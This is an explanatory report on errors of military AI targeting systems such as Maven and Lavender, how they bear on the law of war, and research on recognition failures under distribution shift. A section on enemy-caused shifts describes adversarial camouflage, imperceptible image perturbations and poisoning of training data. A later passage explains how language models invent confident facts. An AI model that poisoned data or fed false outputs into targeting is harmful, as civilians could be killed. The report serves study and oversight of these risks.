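# Errors of military AI and the tools for checking it against the law of war

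## Where AI enters an attack and what the law of war requires

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgment, such as recognizing a tank in drone video, ranking targets, or steering a missile through its last seconds of flight. Most of it uses machine learning, in which developers give a program many examples and the program builds a model from them to apply to new cases. Armed forces also use such software for maintenance, logistics and office work. Its mistakes do the most harm when it helps decide what a force will attack. Those decisions are subject to the law of war, also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict, which sets rules for how the parties to a war may use force.

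The United States now relies on AI in targeting on a very large scale. On February 28, 2026, it opened Operation Epic Fury, a campaign of air and missile strikes on Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at a conference in September that a software platform called the Maven Smart System had helped US forces hit 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. Another official at the conference said the platform had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Neither figure measures how many of the targets were the right ones.

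### From sensor to strike

Soldiers call the steps of an attack the kill chain. A force finds an object, identifies it, chooses a weapon, approves the attack, fires, and checks the result (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *What is the kill chain*). AI can enter at any of these steps, in different forms. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, warn against treating these forms as one thing, because a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. For example, software that recommends people to kill raises worries about who is really deciding, while the main worry about a missile that homes in on a tank a soldier has already picked out is whether it works.

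Finding targets requires searching more images than any staff can view. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Computer-vision models trained on labeled pictures do the first search of the video or satellite images, and a yellow box appears on the user's screen around each candidate. Maven mainly gathers these detections. The software company Palantir builds the platform, which grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon program for bringing AI to the armed forces. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, combined 179 data sources on a single map.

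Identification is the harder step, because a correctly detected object can still be the wrong target. In October 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, an early Maven model detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, who survived but lost an arm, later said that he and the two friends killed in the attack were farm laborers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review, as Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*. If Barakat's account is right, the model correctly detected a vehicle, but a person wrongly judged it to be a target.

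A decision-support system is software that analyzes data and recommends targets, weapons or plans to a human who decides. Some of these systems make the initial inference that a person is an enemy. One is Israel's Lavender, which Wood and colleagues describe from press interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. It gives each person in a database a risk score based on phone metadata, social media connections and changes of address, and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. A companion system, Gospel, does similar work for buildings and infrastructure. Israel says that a human operator approves every lethal action.

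An algorithm in Maven helps users choose a weapon by proposing and ranking the aircraft or other means available near a target. Users compare these by time to strike, distance and fuel. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are a more recent addition. Analysts can use them to ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and draft possible courses of action. In the Iran campaign, US forces reportedly used Maven with Anthropic's model Claude to identify priority targets and help select munitions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The Pentagon has since had a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms and labeled the company a supply-chain risk, so the model used in Maven may change.

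People still approve strikes, at least formally. According to CSIS, analysts review and validate Maven's labels, and a user orders the strike from the same screen. Maven labels, sorts, proposes and transmits, and it shows where civilian populations are, but none of the functions CSIS lists determines whether an object is a lawful target or whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. In *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (Schogol, 2026), retired Air Force general David Deptula draws the official distinction between "AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain."

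The value of that line depends on how much time people have. Stanley stated in a sworn declaration, which Schogol also reports, that US forces used AI to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. That averages about one target every three minutes. Many teams worked in parallel, and planners had presumably prepared a good part of the list before the war, so the average doesn't show how long anyone looked at a particular target. The staffing figures may be more informative. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Some of the additional people in the 2003 cell had only moved data between machines, but others may have been able to notice an error. A coalition of civil society groups argued in June 2026 that human approval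 at this pace risks becoming "rubber-stamping," according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026).

At the moment of firing, an autonomous weapon can take over. Unlike Maven, it selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. Simple autonomous weapons, such as missiles that home in on radar emissions, have existed for decades. Newer ones use recognition models for the "last mile" of an attack. Ukrainian manufacturers, for example, sell a module that lets a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut the link to its operator. The algorithm in South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile learned from more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this equals less than ten hours of film at cinema speed, and they doubt that it is enough. The comparison is rough, since carefully chosen stills vary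 more than consecutive film frames. More ambitious systems plan and fly a whole engagement. The German company Helsing has let its Centaur software fly a Gripen fighter, with a supervisor on board, against another Gripen flown by a human pilot.

After the strike, the operator uses surveillance feeds to see what happened. If those feeds could not show the people inside a building before the attack, they may well not show them afterwards.

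### The rules that apply

The main written rules stand in Additional Protocol I, a treaty of 1977 that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

| Rule | Articles | What an attacker must do | AI-related error that threatens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 51, 52 | Attack only combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives | Misidentification: a civilian or a civilian object passes for a target |
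| Doubt about status | 50(1), 52(3) | Treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt; presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use | A label or score that conceals how uncertain it is |
| Proportionality | 51(5)(b), 57(2) | Refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated | A wrong estimate of how many civilians are present |
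| Precautions | 57 | Take constant care to spare civilians; do everything feasible to verify the target; choose means that avoid or reduce civilian harm; call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Data that nobody has checked |

An object counts as a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralization would offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time." A warehouse can therefore be a lawful target one week and a protected object the next without looking any different. A model that recognizes warehouses, however accurately, cannot determine from that alone whether one is a lawful target.

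In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), the lawyers Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett point out that a strike is technically precise if it hits the intended target, even when someone has misidentified that target. They add that proportionality is a judgment that depends on context and has no formula. An algorithm may improve one part of that judgment, the estimate of how many people are in a building, but someone still has to weigh the harm to those people against the military advantage.

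The table's pairing of errors with rules is a first approximation, and one fault can involve several rows. Suppose a force correctly identifies an isolated rocket launcher, but a group of civilians reaches the spot before the missile does. The identification is still correct, but the estimate of civilian harm is now wrong, and the force must call off the attack if the change becomes apparent. In another case, a database might still list a building under a use that ended years ago. Dorsey and Moffett mention outdated data as a possible cause of the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Such an error leads to misidentification, though the legal failure may be that the force did not check the data.

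A mistake is not automatically a violation, because lawyers judge an attacker by the information reasonably available at the time. How much certainty the law demands is disputed. An attacker must do what is feasible to verify a target, and feasibility depends on circumstances, including the time available. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that chooses a fast, AI-enabled method of attack cannot use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. This is a sensible reading of Article 57, since otherwise a force could reduce its duties by attacking faster, but states that value speed have an obvious reason to resist it.

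By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed. The treaty therefore does not bind the states whose use of AI in targeting has drawn most attention. Most of the same obligations still bind them under customary law, which grows out of general practice that states accept as law. A customary rule can bind a state that has not formally accepted it, an official of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the Charity & Security Network. The online casebook of the ICRC, the Geneva-based guardian of the law of war, lists the rules on the conduct of hostilities as part of both the Protocol and customary law. ICRC lawyers apply the customary rules to civil wars too.

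The United States accepts distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as binding on its forces. The rule for cases where civilian status is in doubt is less settled. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual once stated that customary international law contains no presumption of civilian status, but a 2023 revision told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires parties to review whether new weapons are lawful, and lawyers disagree on whether customary law extends that duty to other states.

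### Where errors come from, and what Kuntz concludes

In *Artificial Intelligence and War* (June 2025), the defense analyst Carol Kuntz sorted the errors of military AI by source. Some come from the training data, because the battlefield has changed since developers collected it or an enemy has tampered with it. Others come from the type of algorithm. A language model can produce a fluent falsehood, and a goal-seeking system can go wrong because its designers left something out of the goal. The rest come from users who accept an output because a machine produced it or because it fits what they already believed.

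The classification is useful because it points to different remedies. New training data, for example, will not help an operator who trusts the screen too readily. But the classification does not cover an out-of-date entry in a target list, which is neither a flaw in training data, since no model need have learned from it, nor a flaw in the algorithm that passes it along. The user who relies on the entry may have no sign that anything is wrong. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute observes in the institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that real systems also string several models together, each with its own flaws, so that one model's error becomes the next one's input.

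Kuntz also distinguishes accuracy from robustness. Accuracy is how often a system is right in the conditions where it has been tested, and robustness is how well that accuracy holds up in different conditions. A soldier behind a bush needs accuracy, so that a missile hits a particular tank that day and nothing else, while a commander planning next month's operation needs robustness, because nobody has yet measured anything on that battlefield. In a later article, CSIS's *Help Wanted*, Kuntz gives the example of an algorithm trained on Russian tank models to identify enemy tanks. It may perform excellently on its original test, but in an operation where a member of the US coalition also drives Russian tanks, it would mark friendly tanks for attack. The original test score would not reveal this problem.

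Kuntz argues that without tools that predict accuracy in new conditions, a government cannot responsibly claim that its AI is effective or that its use is lawful. Proportionality compares expected harm with anticipated advantage, and a commander who cannot predict what a system will hit can estimate neither. Weapons used on decoys or friendly vehicles also bring no military advantage. In 2025 she saw no sign that the Pentagon had such measures across the department, though some individual programs had excellent ones. She wanted AI kept out of target identification in firing networks until such tools were in use, even where a human gives the final order, because a person under extreme time pressure may add little.

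The law requires feasible care rather than statistical forecasts, so the absence of a forecast does not by itself make an attack unlawful. Commanders have always acted on the word of analysts, informers and pilots whose error rates nobody knew. But human errors are at least somewhat scattered, while a flaw in a shared model can cause the same error at every similar target, and a campaign that strikes hundreds of targets a day leaves little time to notice. Kuntz's demand for prediction therefore seems better justified for AI than for a single analyst.

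### Precision or prohibition

Those who expect AI to make attacks more precise begin with the failings of war as humans have fought it. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Schogol that his forces collected far more information than their analysts could process. Better use of that information could help someone notice a family in the house next to a target. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the hope that AI could make the vetting of targets faster and more accurate, and so give commanders more assurance that they can keep civilian harm down. Some go further and argue that careful rules, written and tested in peacetime, would control an autonomous weapon better than a frightened operator with seconds to decide. Kuntz is drawn to that view, provided the predictive tools exist.

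Others hold that an algorithm should never select people as targets. The ICRC, whose proposals Kuntz describes, wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, where no civilians are present, within limits on area, duration and scale, and under effective human supervision. Its practical objection to targeting people is that software would have to distinguish active fighters from civilians and from fighters who are wounded or surrendering. It also objects on moral grounds that handing over a decision to kill takes away human agency and responsibility and offends the dignity of the person killed.

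Better technology could in principle remove the practical reason, but not the moral one, whatever the tests show. Kuntz still opposes the proposed bans, mainly because human control over each target would sacrifice the speed that makes such networks worth having. She concedes a presumption against targeting people, and doubts that anyone could build an accurate algorithm for targeting them without extensive clues from context. Human Rights Watch calls for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system, including systems that are not autonomous weapons, such as Maven and Lavender. Its premise, which is close to Kuntz's, is that an attacker who cannot foresee how a system will behave cannot comply with the law. The two disagree about what to do until the checking tools are available, and about whether the existing rules will be enough after that.

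Evidence could settle whether AI spares civilians, but so far the evidence is poor. Shabibi looked at Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's models in December 2017, and found that civilian harm increased, with no sign that the software had reduced it. US strikes there also became more frequent in those years, and which of them used the models is still secret, so the finding weakens the claim that AI spares civilians but doesn't show that AI caused the deaths. Dorsey and Moffett cite reports of around 1,700 civilian deaths in the recent fighting in Iran, but those reports can't show how many civilians would have died in the same campaign without AI. It can be unclear even whether a particular strike used AI. When Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, looked into a US strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the US military said it had "no way of knowing" whether that strike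 was one of 85 that an official had described as using AI.

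## Recognition errors when the battlefield differs from the training data

Researchers can't easily measure how AI affects civilian harm in a real campaign, but they can test a recognition model on images whose contents they know. Recent tests cover radar, thermal and ordinary camera images of vehicles and drones. Models that score above 85 out of 100 on images like those they were trained on have lost a third of that score when the vehicles were camouflaged, and about three quarters when the scenery changed.

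### How a classifier learns

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class on a fixed list. In an example from Kuntz, developers collect many images of tanks, military trucks and school buses and label each one. A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. The classifier, usually a neural network, multiplies and adds these numbers using millions of adjustable values called weights, and ends with a score z for each of the K classes. A standard formula, called softmax, turns the scores into figures between 0 and 1:

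p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

The weights start out roughly random, so the first answers are guesses. For each training image, the training program computes a penalty, which is large if the correct class got a low score, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that penalty. It repeats this until the average penalty over the training images is low.

This procedure favors any arithmetic that separates the pictures labeled "tank" from the rest, even if it has nothing to do with tanks. Developers then measure accuracy on labeled images they held back from training. If those images come from the same source as the training images, a high score is good evidence of accuracy on further images from that source but weak evidence of accuracy on any others.

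Softmax also helps explain how a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence. The figures for the listed classes always add up to 1, even when the vehicle's type is not on the list, so one of those classes may still receive a figure close to 1. Kuntz recommends adding a class for "other" vehicles. This helps, but the network learns that class from examples too, and the examples can't cover everything.

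A detector must find an object, draw a box around it and name it. Researchers usually grade detectors by mean average precision (mAP), given here on a scale from 0 to 100. The score rises as the detector finds more of the real objects, raises fewer false alarms and fits its boxes more closely. It isn't the percentage of objects identified correctly. Scores from different studies are hard to compare because studies differ in how closely a box must fit.

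### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an image and y its correct label. P(x, y) describes how often each combination occurs. Distribution shift means that P(x, y) differs between the battlefield and the training data. P(x, y) can be written as P(x) · P(y | x) or as P(y) · P(x | y), where the bar means "given," and the shift can come from a change in any of these factors.

| What changes | Formula | Military cases |
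|---|---|---|
| The inputs (covariate shift) | P(x) changes; P(y \| x) stays the same | Trees come into leaf; crews camouflage their tanks; the sensor looks down at a steeper angle |
| The mix of classes (label shift) | P(y) changes; P(x \| y) stays the same | A few military vehicles move among many civilian ones |
| The meaning of a sign (concept shift) | P(y \| x) changes | School buses begin to carry troops; both sides drive the same tank |

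Kuntz illustrates a change of inputs with a model that finds Russian forces in a forest. Its training photographs show winter exercises, when the trees are bare, but the invasion comes in spring and the tanks are well camouflaged. The correct answers have not changed, since a camouflaged tank is still a tank, but the model was never trained on such pictures. Training it on new labeled examples can correct this kind of error, if those examples can be obtained.

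The mix of classes can change even if the vehicles look the same. Developers may train a network on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles so that it learns both well, but in a city almost every vehicle is civilian. An ambiguous picture there is far more likely to show a civilian truck, yet the network's estimates still reflect the even mix. This is one reason false alarms can outnumber real finds when targets are rare. Biased data collection can have the same effect. In another of Kuntz's examples, experienced soldiers search the villages with the heaviest guerrilla presence and label many everyday objects there as suspect. A model trained on their labels will mark too many objects as suspect in a village with hardly any guerrillas, and tired or inexperienced troops may act on the model's labels.

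Better recognition does not help when an object's appearance no longer shows whether it is a target. If an army starts to move troops in school buses, a classifier can recognize every bus and still misjudge which are targets. Likewise, in Kuntz's example of a coalition member that drives Russian tanks, a classifier can recognize the tanks and still mistake an ally for an enemy. The image does not show the difference, so the force needs other information, such as where its allies are or who boarded the bus. The army can also stop using school buses within a day, and a model retrained to treat them as troop carriers would then put children at risk.

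### Learning the background instead of the vehicle

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) describe brittleness as an often rapid decline in a model's performance outside its training data, even after variations that a person would expect to be irrelevant. A common cause is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't part of the object it is meant to recognize.

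*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured such a shortcut in synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds images of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and in any weather. For more than 25 years, researchers have compared recognition methods on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicle types, which modern networks classify with about 99 percent accuracy. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, then trained and tested a network on these frames. The network still identified the missing vehicle's type 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The ground in the images must therefore differ between vehicle types, but the details of how the images were collected, which might explain the difference, are not public.

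This experiment shows only that the shortcut was available. To test whether it causes errors, Shaya used a newer set of drone radar images, introduced in *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scenery. A network trained on the two plainest kinds, sandstone and bare soil, was 96.8 percent accurate on held-back images from the same scenes, but 22.8 percent accurate in factory, city and woodland scenes. When Shaya blanked out most of the background in both the training and test images, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8 percent, so the background had caused some of the errors.

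The background explains only part of the drop. Even the network that received little besides the vehicle fell from 94.7 percent to 30.8 percent. The ground still visible around each vehicle may account for more of the loss. The scores on familiar scenery are probably also too high, since images of one vehicle from neighboring directions are nearly identical and may have been in both the training set and the set used for checking.

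First training a network on radar images in general did not stop it from relying on the background. Shaya tested SARATR-X, which had been trained this way on about 180,000 images. With the vehicles removed, it was still right 79 percent of the time, six percentage points more than the other network, so it could draw even more from the background. In the new scenes of the second dataset, it was right only 16.8 percent of the time. Neither problem was visible in its score on the ordinary MSTAR test, which was identical to the other network's.

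Recording equipment can also cause recognition errors. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, tested programs that search thermal images for drones. Some false detections were of text that the equipment had printed over the image. In another sequence, the contrast changed abruptly, apparently because the camera adjusted it automatically, and the program stopped detecting a drone that was still visible.

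### The Air Force trial and later measurements

The best-known military case became public in December 2021, when Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a trial of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time," while its confidence was 90 percent. He blamed the training data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the trial cannot show which change caused the errors.

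A poor recognizer can still help people who check its work. In a US Army test from the same period, an AI on its own reached 44 percent precision, meaning more than half of the objects it flagged were not real targets. But analysts who used it to decide where to look exceeded 95 percent, compared with about 85 percent without it, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

Shaya has since isolated the effect of the viewing angle. The second radar dataset contains images taken at 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees below the horizontal. Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of these angles, always with 230 images per vehicle type, and tested them at the angles left out. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83 and 89 percent at that angle. At the omitted angles, average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent when it was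 30 degrees away and 26 percent when it was 45 degrees away.

Recognition was worse when only some vehicle types lacked training images from an angle than when all of them did. Shaya trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees, and of ten other types only at 15. At 60 degrees, the network identified those ten correctly 9 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent when no type had training images at that angle. In nearly 90 percent of cases it mistook them for one of the 30 types, presumably because it had learned to associate steep views with those types.

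A force will probably have its best pictures of the enemy vehicles it most wants to find. If its collection lacks civilian trucks at some angle, the model may endanger civilians by labeling those trucks as known military types, yet still perform well enough on real military vehicles to seem trustworthy. Shaya used only civilian vehicles in this experiment and counted wrong labels rather than measuring confidence scores, so it doesn't show how much confidence such a model would assign to its mistakes.

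Camouflage has a smaller but still serious effect. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organization TNO trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged (*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*). It scored 86.6 mAP on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, a covering meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. Foliage lowered the score most. The pictures were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicles remained clearly visible, and the difficulty was telling similar types apart. Recognition would probably be harder from a drone high above a forest. However, the camouflaged test set was small, with 303 images of seven types.

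Thermal cameras work without daylight but have other weaknesses. In Lenhard and colleagues' main test, the detector that missed the fewest drones still missed 42 percent of them, and more than a third of its detections were false. A larger model gave few false alarms but missed 54 percent of the drones. It missed 12 percent of drones seen against water and 68 percent of those seen against urban scenery. It also missed 65 percent of drones whose temperature was close to that of their surroundings, compared with 38 percent of the others. An operator who had seen it tested only against water would greatly overestimate its reliability in a city.

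Changing the camera reduced detection accuracy even when the targets stayed the same. Lenhard and colleagues used recordings in which two thermal cameras filmed the same drone flights. On images from the sharper camera, a detector trained on that camera's images scored 69 mAP, while one trained on the other camera's images scored 46. There was hardly any loss in the opposite direction. The cameras also had different viewpoints and fields of view, which may have affected the scores.

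Detectors trained on civilian pictures do poorly on military footage. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) ran eight families of publicly available detectors on new footage of people and vehicles from a military site in France and a test site in Norway. Although the detectors only had to tell people from vehicles, the best reached an average precision of only about 29 out of 100, and none reached 10 on small objects seen from the air under a stricter scoring rule. Some of the loss came from details that hardly matter, such as a predicted box that left out a tank's gun barrel. The study included no detector trained on military footage, so its results don't show how much of the poor performance came from unfamiliar data and how much from difficult scenes.

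Training can raise a model's accuracy on clear pictures while barely improving it in bad weather. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) covered photographs of 18 military vehicle types with increasing amounts of simulated snow. They measured robustness as the average accuracy over all amounts of snow, divided by the accuracy on clear pictures. When they trained the final layer of one model on military vehicles, its accuracy on clear pictures rose from 55.6 to 88.0 percent, but its robustness fell from 54 to 36 percent. Multiplying accuracy by robustness gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30 percent before the training and 32 percent after it. The training therefore brought almost no benefit in snow, but a developer who tested only clear pictures would have reported a gain of 32 points.

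### Shifts that an enemy causes

Most of the changes described so far can happen unintentionally, but an enemy can also cause them on purpose. Camouflage changes the model's inputs. A decoy changes what a familiar image means, because an object that looks just like a missile launcher may now be an empty shell, and a model that recognizes launchers by shape cannot distinguish the two. Radar can also be jammed, and *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, lists jamming among the disturbances that a robust system must withstand.

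Some changes in appearance are designed to fool an algorithm rather than a human eye. *CNCA* (2024) describes a test in which a detector recognized a plain scale model of a car but misidentified one with a computer-designed pattern. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) presents pictures edited so that vehicles blend into their surroundings but keep their shape. Edited photographs and model cars show that such deception is possible, but not how well it would work on a muddy tank filmed from a moving drone.

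An enemy with access to the image data could fool a classifier without using paint. Kuntz cites a study in which changes too small to see led a classifier to label an academic building as a dinosaur. In their US Naval Institute essay *Artificial Intelligence*, Jatho and Kroll (2022) mention research suggesting that current methods may never be free of this weakness. They recommend that armed forces plan for deception of AI as they have long planned for camouflage, with doctrine and surrounding systems that keep decisions sound when the AI is deceived.

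Poisoning happens earlier, when the enemy gets false or altered examples into the training data. The model then learns an error that its developers may not notice. Kuntz also uses the term for manipulated inputs. The enemy can poison the data without breaking into a computer. In Kuntz's example, an enemy's missiles always swerve to the right before impact during years of exercises, and the defender trains an interception algorithm on the recorded flights. Just before the war, the enemy reprograms the missiles to swerve left.

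Scarce data may make it easier to poison a model's training set. Access to operational images is often restricted, so *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues, 2026) used 959 photographs of military vehicles collected from the web. Nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with those photographs. But a developer who depends on public images has limited control over who supplied them, and an enemy knows that developers want images of its vehicles.

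### Whether more data or more sensors would solve it

There is good evidence that more data helps. In one experiment, Fokkinga and colleagues trained a detector with only eight real photographs of each vehicle type, and adding AI-generated pictures raised its score by up to 8 points. Stein and colleagues used an image-editing model to add camouflage to ordinary training photographs, which raised the score on real camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9 without lowering it on uncamouflaged ones. Black bars drawn across the pictures also raised the score, to 62.6, apparently because the detector had to recognise partly hidden vehicles. In Lenhard and colleagues' tests, the score on one dataset ranged from 13 to 75 depending on the training data, but only from 65 to 76 depending on the model.

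But the same studies suggest that the amount of training data matters less than how closely it matches the conditions of use. The smallest of Lenhard and colleagues' three main training sets transferred best to the most varied test set. Scenes with buildings were among the hardest in that varied dataset, even though they made up 43 percent of its training pictures. In Shaya's angle experiment, a network trained on images taken at 30 degrees scored 71 percent at 45 degrees, and replacing half of those images with views at 15 degrees lowered the score to 64 percent. A larger total number of images might have avoided that loss, but Shaya did not test this.

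Training on unrealistic artificial images can make recognition worse. In Stein and colleagues' study, the two editing models produced convincing leaves and nets but poor multi-spectral camouflage. Training on their images lowered the score on real vehicles with this camouflage from 75 to 71 with one editing model and to 67 with the other. After the team adjusted the better editing model with 14 real examples, the score rose to between 77 and 80, though the test included only 69 images of vehicles with this camouflage.

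Real images that cover the range of battlefield conditions are hard to get. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that a model becomes brittle when its training data contain too much from one vantage point and too little from others. Makers of driverless cars can film more streets, but military developers may need pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles, which are harder to get. The 40-vehicle radar dataset took a year and a half to collect, even though it used civilian vehicles that the team could park where it liked. Most of its images were recorded at night, in light wind and without rain. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, found that a public set of military drone images did not cover the range of real conditions, and created grayscale, thermal, night-vision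 and obscured versions of the data. Such versions can be useful for training, but *ATRNet-STAR* warns that simulated obstructions do not look like real ones in its radar images.

Jatho and Kroll observe that models trained on a specific distortion, such as noise in a video feed, can match or exceed people on that distortion without improving on others. No amount of training images would enable a model to tell from a picture that a bus now carries soldiers.

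Several sensors should be more reliable than one because they fail under different conditions. Infrared cameras, for example, work in the dark, when ordinary cameras fail. Kuntz argues that a vehicle that looks like a Russian tank, contains the same metals and gives off the same heat probably is one. A model trained on all these signals would probably be accurate and robust. To fool it, an enemy would have to deceive every sensor at once.

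Jatho and Kroll consider it an open question whether additional sensors help against an enemy who is actively working against them. Each sensor can still be deceived, and every added input gives the enemy more combinations to try. Each sensor also needs its own training data. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) reports large differences within and between existing infrared drone datasets, which make it difficult for a detector to work well across them. Kuntz herself says that nobody has systematically demonstrated that multi-sensor models would stay accurate in a future battle. Additional sensors seem likely to help when a vehicle is under a net or in the dark, but they do less when an allied crew is using a Russian tank, because the tank's metal, heat and shape are all genuine.

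### Measuring drift and retraining

If a model can't be made safe against every change, its users need to notice when conditions no longer match the training data. Commercial companies have dealt with this problem, called drift, for years. Kuntz reports that many measure how far incoming data differ from the training data, and some estimate how the difference affects accuracy. Some also have rules for how quickly to replace the oldest training data with new examples. She calls this practice adaptive learning and recommends it to the armed forces.

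Comparing inputs with the training data requires no labels, so a computer can do it continuously. The comparison estimates whether P(x) has changed, and it could trigger an alarm when spring arrives in the forest. But it can miss a change in P(y | x). If the army takes over school buses but they look the same and travel the same roads, the incoming pictures will match the training data as well as they did before.

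Measuring a model's accuracy requires someone to establish what the objects really were, and a force may never learn what it hit. Accuracy can instead be estimated from the model's own confidence, but *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) shows that methods of this type tend to overestimate how well a radar detector performs after conditions shift. The Air Force program would have passed such a check because its confidence was 90 percent.

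The paper proposes comparing the model's outputs with the mix of labels in the training data instead. The method calculates the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. A large distance indicates that performance has dropped. In the paper's theoretical analysis, the estimates stay accurate even when the mix of labels that the detector assigns has changed substantially. However, the training mix may be a poor basis for comparison when the real share of targets has changed, as it would when a model moves from a test range to a city.

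Shaya suggests a simpler safeguard for viewing angles. The system always has a record of the angle at which it took an image, so it can look up the nearest angle at which it has training images of each candidate type. If the gap is large, it passes the image to an analyst. This uses existing records and doesn't require a better network. The same check could work for the season or the type of camera if developers recorded them for every training image, but many don't. Lenhard and colleagues found that four of the nine thermal datasets they reviewed had no record of which infrared band the camera used.

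Retraining on recent data is the usual response to drift, but it can cause new errors. Liezenga and colleagues trained one detector further on civilian drone images. Its score on military footage shot from the air rose from 19 to 26, but its score on footage shot from the ground fell from 30 to 22. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a similar effect could occur in weapons. A system trained on many landscapes, but then tuned and tested only in temperate Europe, may perform poorly in the tropics even though its training data included them. A retrained model therefore needs testing on the old conditions as well as the new ones. If the new examples are detections that users of the old model accepted, that model's mistakes can also become labels in the new training data.

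*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress require companies to prove that military AI is robust before the government buys it. Such a rule could have exposed the weakness in the Air Force program if the test had included a second viewing angle. It would not detect drift after the purchase, and each retraining produces a new model that the original test did not cover.

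## Errors made by language models, goal-seeking systems and linked algorithms

Better training images would not prevent every error. A language model can invent a fact about a building even when every database describes the building correctly. A system that plans attacks can pursue exactly the goal its designers stated and still do something they would never have approved. When one program passes its results to another, small errors can add up to a large one.

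### Why language models give false or changing answers

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula, which image classifiers also use, turns the scores into probabilities. The program usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The first stage of training uses billions of words of text to adjust the model's weights so that each actual next token becomes more probable.

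A language model's training favors text that resembles the training text, whether or not it is true. If many documents mention a fact, the most likely continuation is usually correct. But if an analyst asks which unit occupies a small compound that no document mentions, many unit names would fit the sentence, and the model may give an invented one in the same confident military prose as a real one. Such inventions are called hallucinations.

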